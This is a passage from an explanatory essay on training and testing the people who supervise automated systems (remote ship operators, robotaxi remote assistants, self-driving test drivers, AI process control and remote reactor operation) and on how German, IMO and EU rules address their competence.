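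In one exercise, a ship sailed through fog banks off Land's End while its displayed position drifted by 300 metres every two minutes. Cadets and moderately experienced navigators took eight minutes on average to notice, by which time the error had reached 1.2 kilometres. The most experienced navigators noticed almost at once and needed about 15 seconds to confirm and report it. Overlaying the radar picture on the electronic chart would have exposed the error.

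Before the exercises, 82.5 per cent of cadets said they trusted their navigation systems only slightly, but their behaviour suggested more trust. The researchers thought this might be partly because an instructor had set up the simulator, and cadets don't expect an instructor to give them faulty equipment.

This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it. It had no comparison group that trained without a simulator, and it didn't measure whether trust rose during training. The study does show that inexperienced navigators can rely on a false display for several minutes, even when they describe themselves as cautious.

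The questionnaire sample also seems to be smaller than 75. The cadets' percentages match whole numbers of people out of 40 but not out of 75; for example, 82.5 per cent is 33 out of 40. The experienced group's answers divide into thirds, so the group may have had as few as three members.

Zhang and colleagues also misreport one result. They write that 20 per cent of participants were neutral about whether training improved the calibration of trust, and that 5 per cent disagreed that it did. The cadets were actually asked, before the exercises, whether training would help a mariner detect, report and stop a cyber-attack. Several later said their first impression had been wrong.

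In another exercise in the study, a ship's rudder jammed hard over and its engine went to full ahead as it entered the port of Valencia. Participants noticed within seconds but hesitated for an average of 40 seconds before starting an emergency response. The ship hit the rocks after 2 minutes 40 seconds, so the hesitation used up a quarter of the time available. The researchers had made the grounding unavoidable, but in a real case those seconds might matter, and a crew ashore could lose more time to delays in the communication link.

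Instructors can reduce misplaced trust by occasionally setting up a display wrongly and then explaining the error, as the Berlin experimenters did with their diagnostic aid.

### Remote help for driverless cars

Waymo's driverless cars can send a question to a remote assistant, such as whether a lane is closed. The company says the car still does the driving and can reject the assistant's suggestion. In February 2026, Waymo told US Senator Edward Markey that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant.

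This ratio is possible because assistants answer requests instead of watching every car. They don't have to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving, but they can't help a car that fails to detect its own problem.

Remote assistants can also give a car the wrong answer. In January 2026, according to a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, sent a remote assistant a query about whether a school bus had its warning signals on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car passed the bus. Training therefore needs to teach assistants to read camera images carefully and to say when an image is unclear.

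The number of assistants needed also depends on whether cars request help at the same time. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco disabled many traffic lights at once. Waymo said its cars could treat dark lights as four-way stops but sometimes requested confirmation, and that the surge in requests delayed the replies. Stationary cars blocked streets, and the company suspended its service. The cars needed a way to proceed safely without assistants, because faster assistants would have helped only a little.

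Company figures can make the amount of help the cars need look very different. In November 2023 the *New York Times* reported that staff at Cruise, a robotaxi company that has since closed, intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise's chief executive said that cars received remote help 2 to 4 per cent of the time. Both could be true if each intervention was short. At 12 miles an hour, a car covers 2.5 to 5 miles in about 12 to 25 minutes, so help for 2 to 4 per cent of that time would last between 15 seconds and a minute.

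A car's automatic fallback can also cause harm before anyone intervenes. In October 2023, another driver's car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car in San Francisco. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually a safe response to a collision, but here it made her injuries worse. Engineers had to find and fix the fault in the software, because a remote assistant would have had only seconds to realize she was under the car.

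### The Uber crash and other test drivers

Companies usually test a self-driving car with somebody at the wheel who can take over. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The NTSB's investigation gives an unusually complete account of the software and the person supervising it.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and failed to predict her path. It identified a collision risk 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before emergency action, to avoid braking for false alarms, so the warning sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit her.

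Uber's test driver had spent about a third of the trip looking down, and she looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB concluded that her phone had distracted her and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor supervision of its drivers and weak precautions against complacency as contributing causes.

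The driver had completed Uber's training, which covered its ban on using phones while driving, and had driven the same route dozens of times. Some months earlier, the company had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. It filmed its drivers but seldom checked the recordings. More lessons about complacency would probably have helped less than a second person or a system that detected when the driver looked away.

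Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's self-driving system was in control. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash and found that its braking would have prevented the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, but it is consistent with the general argument for leaving last-second interventions to automatic systems.

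Other test drivers have reacted quickly when the car signalled them to take over. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016) found an average reaction time of 0.83 seconds in the reports that companies had to file with California's motor vehicle regulator. Reaction times tended to be longer after more miles of testing, which may reflect growing trust. The companies measured these times themselves, and a driver who takes the wheel quickly may still steer the wrong way. The average also leaves out cases like Tempe, where the warning came too late to be useful.

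Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, decided not to rely on such takeovers. In 2017 its chief executive, John Krafcik, said that employees testing an earlier system on motorways had napped, put on make-up and used their phones. The company had a commercial reason to promote fully driverless cars, but its account agrees with what the NTSB found at Uber.

### AI at the valves, and a reactor at a distance

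A plant run by ENEOS Materials has a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points. Ordinary controllers couldn't manage it well, so operators adjusted its valves by hand. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, trained an AI on a simulator to do the job. In early 2022 the AI controlled the real column for 35 days, and ENEOS Materials formally adopted it in March 2023. The companies say the column used about 40 per cent less steam under the AI than under manual control.

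The steam figure measures the AI's efficiency, but it does not show whether operators would notice the AI making a poor decision or could still control the column if it failed. They used to practise this difficult task at work and now have less reason to, which leads to the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. ENEOS Materials could measure this loss by having operators run the column by hand at intervals and comparing their results with records from before 2022.

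Remote control of nuclear reactors is at an earlier stage. *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, 2026) reports that engineers at Purdue University adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time, the first such experiment in the United States. The university's reactor produces about as much heat as a few electric kettles, while a large power reactor produces some 250,000 times as much. The test is evidence that the technology can adjust a reactor from a distance, but not that a distant supervisor could catch a wrong adjustment. This limitation matters because the new Part 53 rules allow some remote operation.

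### What the law requires

Germany, the IMO and the EU all expect supervisors to be competent, but they regulate different things.

| | Legal force in late 2026 | Training duty | Timed test of intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| German rules for driverless vehicles | Binding | Technical qualification and manufacturer's training | None for the supervisor |
| International code for autonomous ships | Voluntary | National authorities may apply existing seafarers' standards | No binding requirement |
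| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Law, with these duties postponed | Overseers need competence, training and authority | None |

Germany has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas since 2021. A technical supervisor must be able to switch off the vehicle and approve manoeuvres that it proposes, and must contact the passengers if it stops because of a problem. A 2022 ordinance requires supervisors to have a degree in a subject such as mechanical or electrical engineering, or a state technician's qualification. They also need the right driving licence and the manufacturer's training.

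The vehicle must warn the supervisor early enough for a decision, and must stop safely by itself if it can't continue or loses its connection. The proof of safety therefore concerns the vehicle much more than the supervisor. This is sensible for a sudden obstacle, but less reassuring when a vehicle has stopped on a level crossing or proposed a bad route that the supervisor must reject.

IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* took effect on 1 July 2026 for cargo ships. It defines a remote operator as a "qualified person" who operates some or all of a ship's functions from a centre away from the ship. Crew on board and ashore should be able to interpret the system's outputs, verify its decisions and override it, according to Shipping Telegraph's *IMO adopts first ever global code for autonomous ships* (2026).

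The MASS Code leaves much of the detail on training to national authorities. Infomarine's *IMO reaches milestone with the adoption of first ever MASS Code* reports that they "may" consider the existing international training standards for seafarers when they assign roles in a remote centre. The Nautical Institute's *Maritime Safety at the IMO* describes this as the decision "for the present". Those standards require seafarers to demonstrate their skills, but they were written for people on a ship's bridge, not for remote supervisors who may have to step into an emergency on one of six ships over a delayed video link.

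The ship's master keeps overall responsibility even when ashore, but should be on board if anyone else is. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory code by July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Countries will try the voluntary version first, which gives them several years to collect evidence on how remote operators perform.

*MGN 703 information concerning the training and competence of remote operators*, from Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency, applies the training and certificates for crewed workboats to people who operate uncrewed ones. The agency's *RO Certification Framework* (2025) explains that it otherwise approves remote operators' training and competence case by case.

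That framework is part of a pilot scheme, which the Maritime and Coastguard Agency will review and amend, according to its *Remote operator training and certification pilot framework*. The agency's *RO Training Descriptor* combines classroom, practical and simulator training with experience at work. But for some skills, such as reporting a cyber-attack, its *RO Competency Tables M* accept evidence from "one or more" of an approved course, a simulator, practical training or an examination. A candidate could therefore prove they can report a cyber-attack without handling a simulated one.

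Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such AI to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a syllabus, an examination or a maximum response time.

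For uses such as electricity supply, the EU moved to postpone these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in certain regulated products, it moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Sharma and Pursiainen point out in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) that the Act covers safety components in road traffic management and in water, gas, heating and electricity supply, but doesn't prohibit fully automated operation.

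The two articles have gaps that matter for the jobs described here. The Act leaves driverless cars and ships' equipment mainly to the laws for those industries. Its list of critical infrastructure doesn't include chemical plants, although the Act may cover AI that works as a safety component in some of their equipment. AI used only to save steam could fall outside both articles.

None of these rules requires a company to prove that its trained supervisors can intervene in time. US reactor operators, by contrast, must pass an operating test every year, and a designer who relies on operators to act must show that they have enough time to do so.

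### Proposals for testing competence

In a review, Zhang and colleagues argue that remote operators should demonstrate their competence, because completing a course isn't enough. They propose simulator tests with faulty sensors, delayed communications, several ships to supervise and emergency handovers. These conditions are much closer to the real job than supervising a single ship over a perfect link. The review doesn't set a pass mark or report a trial of the tests.

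An EMSA study also aims to describe the competences remote operators need. EMSA's job descriptions require trainee remote navigators and engineers to already hold a seafarer's certificate, which guarantees some experience for now. The cadets off Land's End suggest how valuable experience at sea may be, but fewer people will gain it if crewless ships become common.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose a more general framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They say that organisations should formally appoint overseers and train them for their particular task. They describe three tasks, in order of increasing difficulty: taking control when the AI fails, detecting its errors while it appears to be working, and working with it so well that the two together outperform either alone. A remote assistant who answers a car's questions has had little practice in detecting errors that the car doesn't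 report, so a certificate should state which task its holder has been tested on.

Gaube and colleagues also accept that effective oversight may sometimes be impossible, and warn against giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. Sharma and Pursiainen would leave some tasks entirely to machines, such as balancing an electricity grid within milliseconds. People would approve high-consequence decisions, such as restoring service, and set goals and limits during a crisis. Sharma and Pursiainen also call for substantial investment in simulation-based training and exercises. Like the other proposals, theirs is an argument about how to divide work between people and machines, and nobody has yet compared supervisors trained under it with others.

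A regulator could begin with a fairly simple test in which an operator supervises six simulated ships and one develops a fault at an unannounced time, sometimes with no alarm and sometimes with a delayed video link. The examiner would record how long the operator took to notice, understand and correct the fault, and compare that with the time available before the ship left safe water. The slowest responses would matter most. If they were too slow even after practice, the company would have to give each operator fewer ships or build ships that can operate safely without help for longer.
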